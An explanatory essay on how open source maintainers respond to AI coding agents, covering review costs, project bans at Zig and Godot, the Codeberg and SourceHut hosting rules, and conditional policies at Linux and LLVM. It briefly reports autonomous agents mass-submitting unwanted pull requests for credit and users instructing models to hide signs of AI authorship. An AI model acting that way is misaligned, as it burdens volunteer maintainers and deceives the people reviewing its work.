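# Open source maintainers' backlash against AI agents and its cost to AI development

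## How open source accepts outside work, and what AI takes from it

Open source software is software whose licence lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute its code. Volunteers write much of it, and most projects will consider changes from strangers. Since 2025, projects have also been receiving changes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit, run and submit code with little or no human action between steps. Some projects now refuse AI-written changes, while more accept them under conditions. Others have stopped paying for reports of security flaws, blocked the programs that collect AI training data, or reconsidered their licences. The companies that build the agents rely on these projects, so the reaction may hurt them. Following one small bug fix from start to finish helps show how.

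### From a bug report to a release

Django is a Python framework for building websites. The fix began with *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Robert Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted characters. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the text, although programmers usually read it as only the end of the text. Grosse suggested `\A` and `\Z` as stricter markers for the start and end, called the change trivial, and admitted to not knowing how to submit a patch.

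Someone on the project marked the report "Accepted", and another contributor, Ryan Schave, took it on. Outsiders cannot change a project's code directly. They edit a copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their changes into the project's code. Maintainers, the people with authority to merge changes and publish releases, can then review and accept it. Most of this happens on forges, sites such as GitHub that host code and the tools for working on it.

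A new pull request usually triggers continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. CI catches changes that break something the tests cover, but it doesn't check whether anybody needs them. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database query engine Apache DataFusion, describes plenty of AI-generated code that is correct but solves a problem nobody has, or patches a symptom without fixing the cause. Lamb concedes that people write such code too. CI also uses computing time. DataFusion's test jobs used to start within a minute or two, but in the autumn of 2026, under a flood of AI-generated pull requests, they sometimes waited more than seven hours, until the project moved the tests onto the contributors' own GitHub allowance.

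Then a person reads the change. On the username fix, a reviewer called Tim noticed that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The patch's author confirmed that the old opening marker `^` already rejected that case, restored it, and kept only the `\Z` at the end. Review can also shrink larger changes. One DataFusion pull request had more than 1,200 changed lines when Lamb first reviewed it and 191 when the project merged it.

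Under Django's *Triaging tickets* rules, any community member except the patch's author may review a change and mark it "Ready for checkin". A merger must then give it a final review. Anyone may take any role in this process except merger, according to Django's *triaging-tickets.txt*, and Django describes its mergers as "a small set of people".

After a fix is merged, a maintainer has to publish a release that includes it, and other people's software has to start using that release. The username fix has reached Debian, a Linux distribution whose copy of Django 6.0.2 has the `\Z` in *validators.py*. Django is a dependency of any website built on it, meaning a package the site needs in order to work, so the site gets the fix through Django even if its owners have never heard of Grosse.

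### How few people can merge and publish

Django is unusual in having a team. Open Source Security (2025) examined a catalogue of 11.8 million open source projects and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. The true figure is higher, because the catalogue has no maintainer count for another 4 million. Even among the 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads a month on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, about half had one maintainer. One person often looks after several projects. Roughly 900,000 people maintain npm's 4 million single-maintainer projects.

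Some of those people have left. *weekend at bernies* (2026) analyses 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen package managers. Of these, 48.8 per cent showed regular work or a release in the past year. Another 12.1 per cent were dead, meaning that the owner had archived them or that nobody with write access had responded to a year of issues and pull requests. The rest were dormant or untested. Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had only one account with the right to publish. If that account's owner has gone, a finished fix can sit in the repository and never reach the people who install the package.

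### What a vulnerability report adds

A report of a security flaw has to be handled privately, because attackers could learn of the flaw from a public discussion. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, describes how to do this. The maintainers acknowledge the report within a day or two and check whether the reported behaviour endangers anyone's data or service. If it does, they agree with the reporter on an embargo, a period of secrecy that rarely exceeds 90 days. They write and test a patch in private, obtain a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), and publish the release and the announcement together on an agreed day.

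A few people handle all of these steps. The guide recommends a trusted team of three to seven people for a large project, and in a small one the team may be just the maintainers. GitHub's private copies for security work have no access to CI, so the team must run the tests on its own machines.

Maintainers do much of the work before they know whether a report is true. In early 2026 Django's security team wrote that almost every report was now a variation on an earlier vulnerability, often technically plausible but only sometimes worth fixing, and that duplicates arrived nearly every day. Django's *Week ending 2026-02-22 (Week 08)* (2026) records that one of its Fellows, the maintainers paid by its foundation, spent about 70 per cent of that week on security. A month later, Django's *Week ending 2026-03-22 (Week 12)* (2026) described the difficulty of near-duplicates, which were long submissions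 that someone had to compare line by line to find what was new.

Counts of published CVEs don't include this work. *Security* (2026), a post about the team that handles such reports for CPython, the standard version of Python, records 18 reports arriving through GitHub in 2024, 41 in 2025, and 175 in roughly the first half of 2026. The team closed many of them as ordinary bugs and many others as not bugs at all.

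### When reviewing pays

For most of open source's history, sending a change took effort. Contributors had to learn a project's customs, format a patch and explain it. This filtered out people with good ideas as well as people with bad ones, and projects spent years making it easier to take part. The effort has since nearly vanished. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) observes that a pull request now takes seconds to generate, and adds, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

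Reviewing a contribution involves more than reading it. *respectful open source* (2026), written by a developer who held back a finished fix from an overloaded maintainer, also counts triage, checking for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do), replying, and managing the sender's expectations. Reviewing a single security report can take hours, which is partly why the project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws.

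LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, has a rule of thumb in its AI policy: a contribution should bring the project more than its review takes out. Changes that fail the test are "extractive contributions", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. In symbols, let *p* be the chance that a submission is useful, *V* its value to the project if it is, and *c* the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing pays when

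*p* × *V* > *c*,

or, put differently, when *p* is above *c*/*V*.

If a useful change is worth five hours of maintainers' time and a review takes one hour, reviewing breaks even when one in five changes is useful. The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary project in three different months: one before AI agents arrive, one after, and one in which the maintainers also use AI to review faster.

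| | Before agents | After agents | After agents, with faster review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that one is useful (*p*) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Useful changes | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Value, at 5 hours each | 40 hours | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Review cost (*c*) per submission | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.6 hours |
| Total review time | 20 hours | 60 hours | 36 hours |
| Net result | +20 hours | −15 hours | +9 hours |

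In the second month, the project receives more useful changes than before, but accepting outside work is still a net loss. The fall in *p* causes this loss, and the extra volume multiplies it.

The third month covers the case where *c* falls. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which people who use AI said it cut their review time by more than 40 per cent. With the invented numbers, that is enough to make reviewing worthwhile again. But these are people's own estimates, and about one developer in five said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. The formula also ignores the limit on reviewers' time. A volunteer with 20 free hours a month cannot do 36 hours of reviewing, however much the project would gain from it, so the queue grows. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate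 or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found a similar effect after projects adopted GitHub's automated reviewer. Reviews of human pull requests sped up, but reviews of bot pull requests took longer, and the total burden rose because more pull requests came in.

How *p* has changed in real projects is harder to establish. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 294 repositories in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18 per cent below the analysts' estimate of what it would have been without the change. This is consistent with a fall in *p*, but merge rates are a loose measure of it because overwhelmed projects also turn away good work.

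*V* may have fallen as well. LLVM's maintainers used to review nearly anything a newcomer sent, because a patch suggested interest from someone who might stay for years. Reviewing a poor patch could still be worthwhile if it trained a future colleague, but it trains nobody if the sender pastes the reviewer's comments into a chatbot and returns the output.

GitHub points out that the contributor may get the credit for a submission while the maintainer takes on the upkeep. If a submission takes almost no effort to make, even a slim chance of credit makes it worth sending, including when *p* is far below the project's break-even point. People can respond to this incentive without acting in bad faith. Lamb thinks most of those involved mean well, yet one account opened 12 pull requests on DataFusion in under three hours.

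Projects try to keep the work of reviewing a contribution from outweighing its value. The 239 practitioners that Rahman and colleagues surveyed generally did not reject AI-written pull requests outright, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason based on the project's needs, evidence beyond passing CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. A correct change without these can still take a lot of work to review. Some projects limit who may submit at all, and GitHub has added controls for this.

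### What AI development draws from open source

AI developers train models on public code and the discussion around it. The username ticket suggests why the discussion is useful for training. In a few hundred words, it contains a faulty pattern, an explanation of the fault, a proposed fix, a reviewer's objection and the reply, all attached to code that people went on to use.

They also need working projects, both as software for agents to operate and as a place to test the agents. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark made up of real GitHub issues paired with the patches that developers wrote for them. An agent has to resolve the issue, and the project's own test suite checks whether it has, according to *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The five models tested in that paper solved between 77 and 90 per cent of these tasks. Even Grosse's bug has become test material. *Task-Efficient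 Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) includes the record of an agent that found the two faulty patterns, changed both ends of each as Grosse had first suggested, and wrote a small script to check the result.

An agent can score high on this kind of benchmark and still have a low *p* in a maintainer's queue, because the benchmark starts from issues that developers considered worth fixing. An agent told to find bugs in open source projects has to judge for itself what is worth fixing, which is the judgement Lamb most often finds missing.

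Finally, AI systems run on open source packages such as transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that developers use to load, train and run AI models. Transformers has itself received AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated material that nobody has adequately checked. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. It found 1,786, of which 454 were in transformers, more than in any other project. This may be partly because the transformers maintainers apply the label more diligently.

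A maintainer can withdraw cooperation from one of these uses and leave the others alone. If a project stops accepting outside pull requests, its code stays public and anyone can still train on it. A project that blocks crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, can still release new versions every week. If a sole maintainer quits, the old code stays online and installable, but nobody repairs it. Which of the three suffers when maintainers cooperate less: the training material, the projects that agents work with, or the packages inside AI systems?

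## The case for refusing AI-written work

How much AI developers lose depends partly on why maintainers stop cooperating. A maintainer who refuses AI-written code because it is bad may accept it once agents improve. Better agents are less likely to persuade someone who sees review as a way to train people, or who objects to how companies built the models. Most written project policies on AI stop short of an outright ban, but the maintainers who adopted bans have explained their reasons at length, and many of those reasons would apply even to code that works.

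### Reviewing as a bet on a person

The developers of Zig, a programming language, accept no AI-written contributions. Loris Cro, who handles community work for the Zig Software Foundation, explains why in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Cro compares working with contributors to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". Helping a newcomer finish a patch often takes a maintainer longer than writing the change would, but Zig's team does it because most of a contributor's value comes later, once the person knows the code and has earned some trust.

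The break-even rule for reviewing, *p* × *V* > *c*, leaves out this later value. Let *q* be the chance that the sender becomes a regular contributor, and *F* the value of that person's future work. Reviewing then pays when

*p* × *V* + *q* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose an average first patch is worth one hour to the project but takes three hours to review, a net loss of two hours. If a regular contributor eventually brings in work worth 100 hours, reviewing first patches is still worthwhile as long as more than one newcomer in 50 stays. A sender who only relays a chatbot's answers has almost no chance of becoming a regular contributor, so the patch alone has to justify the review time. A better model would improve the patches, perhaps by enough, but it wouldn't make these senders more likely to stay.

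Zig has received pull requests that did not compile, first attempts 10,000 lines long, and plausible patches from people who denied using a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, but then gave answers containing an LLM's mistakes. Cro calls this misuse of the tool and accepts that a good contributor could use one. But Zig gets more pull requests than its team can review, so time spent on a risky contributor is taken from a safer one. That reasoning suits a popular project, but a project with hardly any volunteers has less choice.

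Zig has expanded its restrictions on AI. The version Tsai quoted in *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* in spring 2026 banned LLMs for issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker. Zig's *Code of Conduct* now also bans paraphrasing a model's output, using a model to correct grammar, brainstorm or find bugs, and talking about chatbots at all. People who don't write English may post in their own language and leave readers to translate. The rules apply only in Zig's official spaces.

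The ban may have kept a large speed-up out of the Zig compiler. The AI company Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Bun's developers kept their own version of the Zig compiler and made it build Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) reports that they did not plan to offer the change to Zig and gave the ban as the reason. A Zig core contributor said the team would have turned down the patch anyway, because it had implications for the language itself.

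Godot, an engine for building video games, has a looser rule based on similar reasoning. When the maintainers announced it on 30 June 2026, they admitted that they had been short of reviewers long before AI but had been able to ignore the problem. Reviewing is tedious, they wrote, but it feels worthwhile when it teaches someone who may become a maintainer. They argued that AI-written code removes this reward because an LLM can't learn from a reviewer's comments. That is a little too strong, since maintainers can put recurring advice in a file for agents to read, though doing so won't produce the new reviewers Godot needs.

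Godot's new policy prohibits:

- autonomous agents and "vibe coding", which means letting a model write the software with little attention to the code
- substantial pieces of AI-written code
- AI-written text in discussions, except machine translations of something a person wrote.

Godot contributors may still use AI for small chores such as code completion, if they disclose it. The older text of Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI use but prohibited only contributions made entirely by AI. Under a separate new rule, people with three or fewer merged pull requests must get permission before they submit a new feature or a major restructuring. This rule applies whether or not they used AI, so maintainers can enforce it without guessing how they wrote the code.

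Godot gives up little finished work by refusing AI. Santra (2026) reports that the project merged about 3,700 pull requests over two release cycles, and that contributors disclosed AI use in 47 of them. Some of the 47 were experiments by Rémi Verschelde, a Godot maintainer. The count excludes contributors who used AI without disclosing it. The Godot Foundation accepted Manus, which makes an AI agent, as a sponsor in November 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Godot Adds AI Sponsor Manus, Rules Still Ban AI Code* (2026), so the policy is not a boycott of AI companies. Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) describes how GameMaker, a commercial rival, adopted the rules for its own contributors the following month. Developers who make games with GameMaker can still use AI as they like.

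The mentoring argument is especially strong for training schemes. Creative Commons, which publishes the well-known content licences, takes on newcomers through Google Summer of Code and Outreachy, which pay people to work on open source. In *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025), its technology team argues that AI tools teach these newcomers the wrong skills, because the team wants them to learn the technologies underneath its projects.

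### Knowing who answers for the code

Zig expects contributors to stay responsible for their changes for a while after the merge, since some faults appear only later. Godot's maintainers argue that AI can't take responsibility for anything and that they can't trust heavy AI users to understand the code well enough to fix it. A project could instead ask contributors to explain their changes, but someone would have to hold those conversations and judge the answers.

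Maintainers also miss the conversation for its own sake. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion of AI at EuroPython 2026, where fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects talked for more than two hours. They kept returning to the loss of human connection, though the organisers had expected to hear about review time. Participants described agents that send pull requests in batches to collect credit. One maintainer redid a bot's small fixes by hand rather than merge them and credit an agent. Wasser, who maintains a tool for acknowledging contributors, had recently banned an account that submitted dozens of pull requests within hours, for issues nobody had yet assessed.

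The fifteen disagreed about AI. Some refused to use it and some had left the industry over the strain, while others had embraced it completely. The group is too small to show how common either view is.

One of them described suspecting that a contributor was an agent, then learning that a person had written the text the night before. Maintainers can just as easily mistake AI-written work for a person's. In PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, Verschelde describes asking suspicious contributors whether they used AI. All of them said they did, but only for the description, because their English is poor.

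Critics of Zig's ban have said it is pointless if nobody can tell who used an LLM. Cro replies that they misunderstand its purpose, which is to decide whom the team invests in. A Godot user makes the same case in *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, writing that detection "doesn't matter, it's about building up people". This only partly answers the critics, because a ban turns away people who admit to using AI and lets in those who hide it well. Zig's team caught some who hid it less well through follow-up discussion, but only after spending effort on them. The ban does give the team a reason to end such discussions early, without arguing about whether the patch is any good.

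### Codeberg's vote

Projects can set rules for their own contributors, and in the summer of 2026 two forges set rules for which projects they would host. The first was Codeberg, a donation-funded alternative to GitHub that belongs to a members' association. Its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit "vibe-coded projects". About half of the active members took part in the vote, which closed on 22 July.

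In a second motion, the members promised that Codeberg would not use its users' code or data to train generative AI. This binds only Codeberg. Outsiders can still copy the public code, and Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, the post that announced the results, invite them to do so with the standard download command. (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open source software.)

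Part of their case is about money. They describe projects with a single developer and almost no users that use at least as much storage and CI time as some of Codeberg's largest community projects. Crawlers add to the load, and drives have become much more expensive.

GEO's *Protecting Our FLOSS Commons from LLMs* also argues that LLMs weaken collaboration. It says people used to share even tiny tools, which others would pick up and start working on together. Now someone with an LLM can write a new tool for a single use and never look at it again. Suspicion makes the remaining collaboration harder, the post argues, because people accuse each other of using LLMs and some users instruct their models to hide the signs. As working together becomes less rewarding, more people generate their own software, which reduces collaboration further. This mechanism is plausible, but the post contains no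 measurements of it.

Codeberg's new clause prohibits projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Borisov points out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause makes no exception for code that a person has since reviewed and gives no test for "mostly". OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) interprets it as allowing projects that merge the occasional AI-written patch.

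Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, objects to that word. In *Codeberg Divides* (2026), he says he can't tell what percentage of several recent projects AI wrote. If authors can't tell, moderators will have to use their own judgement, and developers can't predict whether their projects will be allowed to stay. Ronacher accepts Codeberg's right to decide but would have preferred either a harsher rule against all LLM involvement or a narrower one against automated spam and excessive use of resources.

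Codeberg's informal guidelines partly answer this objection by listing things moderators can see. The rule is unlikely to affect a project with an active community or a substantial history from before LLMs, and Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments. Projects created by autonomous agents may have to go elsewhere, and so may projects that use far more storage and CI than their few developers could have needed if they worked by hand. Codeberg promised not to mass-delete projects or run large-scale automatic scans. But the guidelines also count "heavy use of LLMs" against a project, which is no easier to measure than "mostly". And because the guidelines are informal, developers can't rely on them as they could on the terms themselves.

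マリウス writes every line of code by hand but has still decided to leave Codeberg. In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス objects to the suggestion that a project without a community is hardly worth hosting, since most open source developers work alone. The large number of single-maintainer projects supports this. マリウス would have preferred that authors declare LLM-generated code and that Codeberg put those projects on separate servers with quotas and perhaps a fee. That would address hosting costs more directly than a ban does, but it would still depend on authors telling the truth and would do nothing about the decline in collaboration that worries Codeberg.

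### Whether anyone owns the code

Unclear copyright, one of the reasons given in Codeberg's clause, was also a leading argument for the early bans, before coding agents were common. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, prohibited contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In May the operating system NetBSD classed AI-generated code as presumptively "tainted", so its developers need written approval from the core team before adding any. By 2025 the browser engine Servo also had a ban. As recently as the autumn of 2026, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict "NOT ALLOWED" policy for the mapping software QGIS.

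One copyright worry is that a model may reproduce somebody's code without following its licence, which would expose the project to an infringement claim. Another is that the model's output may have no copyright at all. This matters most for projects with copyleft licences, which require modified versions to be distributed under the same open terms. Projects enforce that requirement through copyright, so they couldn't enforce it on any part of the code that nobody owns.

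In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, developers discussing an AI policy for GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, also raised the possibility that contributors could lose their rights to AI-written code after a project had merged it. AI companies' terms usually give users the rights to the output, but some clauses seemed to imply that a user who later broke the terms could lose those rights retroactively.

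The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open source projects, has been checking AI products' terms on who owns their output, one product at a time. Its entries from August 2026 record that Amazon's terms for its coding assistant leave the output with the user, and that Anthropic assigns any rights it has in Claude's output to customers who use the model through Google's cloud. Such terms offer reassurance that the AI company itself won't claim the code. But a company can only assign rights it has, so its terms cannot settle whether a third party owns the code or whether copyright covers it at all.

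### SourceHut's terms

SourceHut, a smaller forge built around mailing lists, announced its own restrictions in August 2026, about a month after Codeberg's vote. The staff made the decision after a discussion in which, by their account, the community strongly supported some limits. SourceHut cites wasted build time and outages, much as Codeberg does, but says its reasons are mostly political and ethical.

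The first objection is to how companies trained the models. SourceHut argues that these companies took open source code without regard for its authors or licences, and now charge rent for a product that gives little back. It cites the rewriting of the chardet library with an LLM as an example of people escaping copyleft. Ronacher shares some of these concerns but concludes that developers could use LLMs to take power back from large corporations. That may depend on who controls the models, and SourceHut's complaint is about models that private companies own.

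SourceHut calls the climate its biggest concern. It compares the electricity needs of planned AI infrastructure with those of all India, and argues that this demand delays the shift away from fossil fuels. Codeberg's post adds that data centres consume 40 per cent of Frankfurt's electricity, though that figure isn't specific to AI. A small forge can hardly change the total, and SourceHut describes its part as a small contribution, but it thinks software engineers have a duty to act in the institutions they control. It also objects to low-paid work behind AI training, to governments' use of AI for surveillance and deportation, and to what it sees as a loss of skill among users.

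SourceHut concedes that LLMs find real bugs, including security flaws, and that this has made open source software more robust. It also acknowledges that some programmers find LLMs useful for code review and that many report good results when writing code with them. But it judges that the harm outweighs these benefits, so a more capable model would not necessarily change its position.

SourceHut's terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs or other generative AI. They cover source code, artwork, tickets and emails. They also exclude software with generative AI features, however it was written, so a library such as transformers could not use SourceHut as its main host. The word "original" allows copies of outside projects. A Linux developer can keep a personal copy of the kernel on SourceHut and prepare patches there, but the Linux project could not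 use it as its main host.

People may still ask an LLM questions or have it review their work or look for security flaws, as long as they write what they upload. SourceHut discourages these uses but doesn't forbid them. The exception is somewhat inconsistent with the climate argument, since a model uses electricity to review code as well as to write it.

The terms took effect for new projects on 10 September 2026, after two weeks' notice. SourceHut relies on honesty rather than detection software, and will suspend the account of anyone it discovers has lied about using AI. Existing projects that used AI may stay if they adopt compatible rules for future work, and SourceHut says it will act against anyone who harasses their developers. Projects that want to keep using AI must leave, but they have no fixed deadline and can ask for help with the move. This policy is closer to the clear line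 that Ronacher wanted from Codeberg, although SourceHut decides each case individually and allows exceptions.

### Who leaves and who arrives

Both forges have lost some users. *Goodbye SourceHut* announces the departure of Tim Hårek, who relies on LLMs for routine work and proofreading. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that the makers of the Helium browser removed their code from Codeberg in August 2026. They had kept only mirrors there, and Codeberg had banned cryptocurrency projects at about the same time, so the AI rule may not have been the whole reason.

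Other projects have joined Codeberg. The developers of GHCup, which installs Haskell's tools, moved it there after the organiser of *Haskell on Codeberg* warned people about the policy. Gentoo has begun moving its repositories there from GitHub in protest at attempts to push GitHub's Copilot assistant on its developers, according to AI-RADAR's *Gentoo says goodbye to GitHub, heading to Codeberg*.

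These few cases suggest that developers are choosing forges by their view of AI, though they can't show whether the forges are gaining or losing projects overall. Ronacher, who had hoped Codeberg would become a broad European competitor to GitHub, feared such a split. GitHub is one of several destinations SourceHut suggests for projects that want to keep using AI.

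## The case for accepting AI-written work under conditions

Most projects with written rules on AI let contributors use it. Their maintainers share many of the complaints about slop made by those who refuse AI-written work, but they think a person can write code with AI and still understand it, test it and take responsibility for it. So they ask contributors to do those things and mostly let them choose their own tools.

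### A person who answers for the change

The Linux kernel accepts AI-written code if a person takes full responsibility for it. Everyone who submits a patch already had to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, certifying that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's rules for coding assistants forbid AI agents to add that line, because only a person can legally certify this. Whoever signs must review the AI-written code and check that it fits the kernel's licence. A separate "Assisted-by" line records that AI helped. The kernel's developers recently stopped requiring the model's name, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies", according to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

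A signature establishes who is responsible, but the person signing usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced somebody else's code. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* leaves such checks to contributors, who should, for example, make sure that an AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence. Otherwise the foundation, an industry body that supports Linux and many other projects, wants reviewers to treat AI-written code like any other. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, refuses AI-written code because of the same legal uncertainty.

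LLVM adopted its "human in the loop" policy in January 2026. Contributors can use any tool, but they must review what it produces before they ask anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not act in LLVM's online spaces without a person's approval. LLVM also forbids using AI to fix issues labelled as good first tasks, since those exist to teach newcomers. This protects some of the mentoring that Zig's team cares about without refusing all AI-written code. Hora and colleagues found similar exceptions in revisions to other policies. They note that LLVM's community has argued publicly about whether everyday practice matches its policy.

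### Better patches at SwiftTerm

Asking people to take responsibility for AI-written code is more attractive if the code is worth having. Miguel de Icaza (2026) describes how such code improved in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. SwiftTerm is a library for adding a terminal (a text window for typing commands) to an app. De Icaza estimates that AI is involved in about 80 per cent of its pull requests.

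De Icaza first came across AI-written fixes while looking through other people's copies of the project. Those early fixes hid symptoms and left the underlying bugs in place. One person had apparently set an agent to work on every open issue, and none of the results was worth merging. Over the past year the fixes have become roughly right, though many still need work. Users who would once have sent only a bug report now send a patch too. De Icaza welcomes even a flawed patch because it shows somebody ran into a real problem and cared enough to work on it.

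In the break-even rule, *p* has risen, and a submission has some value even when its code isn't usable. De Icaza has also reduced *c* by running AI reviews from two companies on a patch before reading it closely. The reviews find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. De Icaza pays for them, passes the findings to the contributor, and finishes important fixes if the contributor disappears.

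This is one maintainer's account of one library, and the 80 per cent is an estimate. Most of SwiftTerm's contributors also seem to use it, which may explain why de Icaza's experience is so much better than Lamb's at DataFusion, where many AI-written patches solve problems nobody has. De Icaza accepts that a project as big as Godot needs to protect its reviewers and that this style of reviewing is hard to scale when a few people are already overstretched.

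AI review might not save time elsewhere, since GitHub's AI reviewer added to the total workload at projects that adopted it. Xu and colleagues found that maintainers who adopted it then reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests than maintainers who had not yet adopted it, with about 14 per cent more comments on each. De Icaza's method might not attract extra submissions in the same way, because contributors don't see a new reviewer on the project's page, but nobody has measured whether it does.

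De Icaza's team also tried to contribute to Godot. It has built and tested 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of the engine, and it offered one small bug fix as a trial. De Icaza disclosed the use of AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. The team now keeps its improvements to itself, and AI makes its separate copy easy to maintain. The small number of pull requests with disclosed AI use that Godot merged may therefore understate how much useful work the project loses through its ban. However, Godot's reviewers might have turned down many of these improvements anyway, and they would have needed time to assess them all.

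### The terms in 281 policies

Hora and colleagues studied how common each approach is. They took the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, that met a few tests of recent activity. They looked for rules on AI in dedicated policy files, contribution guides, and the files that projects write for coding agents. They found 245 policies and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig, for a total of 281. The three researchers each classified a third of the policies. Two of them also independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on 90 per cent of the judgements.

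| What the policy covers | Permits or encourages AI | Forbids AI | Gives no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Only 15 of the 281 policies, about 5 per cent, forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Policies are stricter about conversation than about code. For example, the maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide comments they believe AI wrote. Maintainers who rely on a person to understand a change need to hear from that person. Some projects accommodate people who struggle with English. Directus, a tool for managing data, lets contributors use AI to draft or translate what they write.

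Of the policies, 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Disclosure of AI use is required in 48.8 per cent, and 43.4 per cent explicitly make the contributor responsible. A few projects ask for much less. The editor toolkit Plate welcomes vibe-coded pull requests, and the browser extension Gemini Voyager tells contributors they do not need to understand every line an agent writes.

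The researchers also recorded what projects do about slop. They found ten measures, which appeared 188 times in total.

| Measure | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 | The database rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
| Ban or block users | 39 | Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans people who keep sending slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Bitcoin's main software project rejects pull requests that agents open or drive |
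| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy, a checker for Python code, closes newcomers' pull requests if an LLM wrote most of them |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | Docusaurus, a website builder, wants significant changes agreed in an issue first |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp, which runs AI models, instructs autonomous agents to drop it from their targets |
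| Label pull requests | 4 | Vitest, a testing tool, marks suspected agents' work and closes it after three days unless a person replies |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks for no more than three open at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase, a server program, takes them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce users publicly | 3 | Ghostty, a terminal program, publishes a list of people who send slop |

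Nearly half of these entries are promises to close bad pull requests quickly, which maintainers could always do. Writing the policy down warns contributors and saves maintainers from arguing each time they close one.

People on Ghostty's list can't contribute to the project again, and Ghostty invites other projects to use the list too, so one bad submission could get someone barred from several projects. That might deter people who send slop in bulk, but it also makes mistakes more serious, since maintainers sometimes suspect people of using AI when they wrote the text themselves. Vouch, a related tool, instead lets a project require that someone it trusts vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer can take part.

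### Who is missing from the surveys

The 83.3 per cent is a share of written policies, which most projects don't have. The search found them in only about 12 per cent of the 2,000 popular repositories. Even if every ban on AI-written code came from this group, only about 2 per cent of the 2,000 would have a ban. Written permission is also uncommon, at roughly 10 to 12 per cent. Projects without a policy may accept AI-written code, reject it case by case, or never have had to decide.

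Projects in the sample are also unusually large. The median repository with a policy has 328 contributors, whereas millions of open source projects have one maintainer. A maintainer working alone may ignore unwanted pull requests and never write a policy. And a policy that covers hundreds of Apache projects counts once, the same as a policy for a single tool.

Apart from the 36 additions, the sample comes entirely from GitHub, so it can miss projects that host their code elsewhere. The Slopfree Software Index, a list of projects that refuse AI, includes Redox OS and the phone operating system postmarketOS, both of which host their own code. Some permissive projects are also outside the sample. ePIC (2026), a physics collaboration designing a particle detector, told its software developers in April that it did not plan to restrict their tools. It proposed to make disclosure optional and keep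 contributors responsible for checking their changes.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 projects and organisations, using policies in force in February 2026. They sorted each by its main approach:

- 40 accept AI-written work under special conditions, such as disclosure
- 14 mainly prohibit it
- 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor used.

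Applying the same rules to contributions made with or without AI appeals to maintainers who don't want to investigate how people work. The curl project, for example, does this for licensing and quality. Its maintainers therefore don't have to decide whether a patch counts as AI-written, but they still have to review it.

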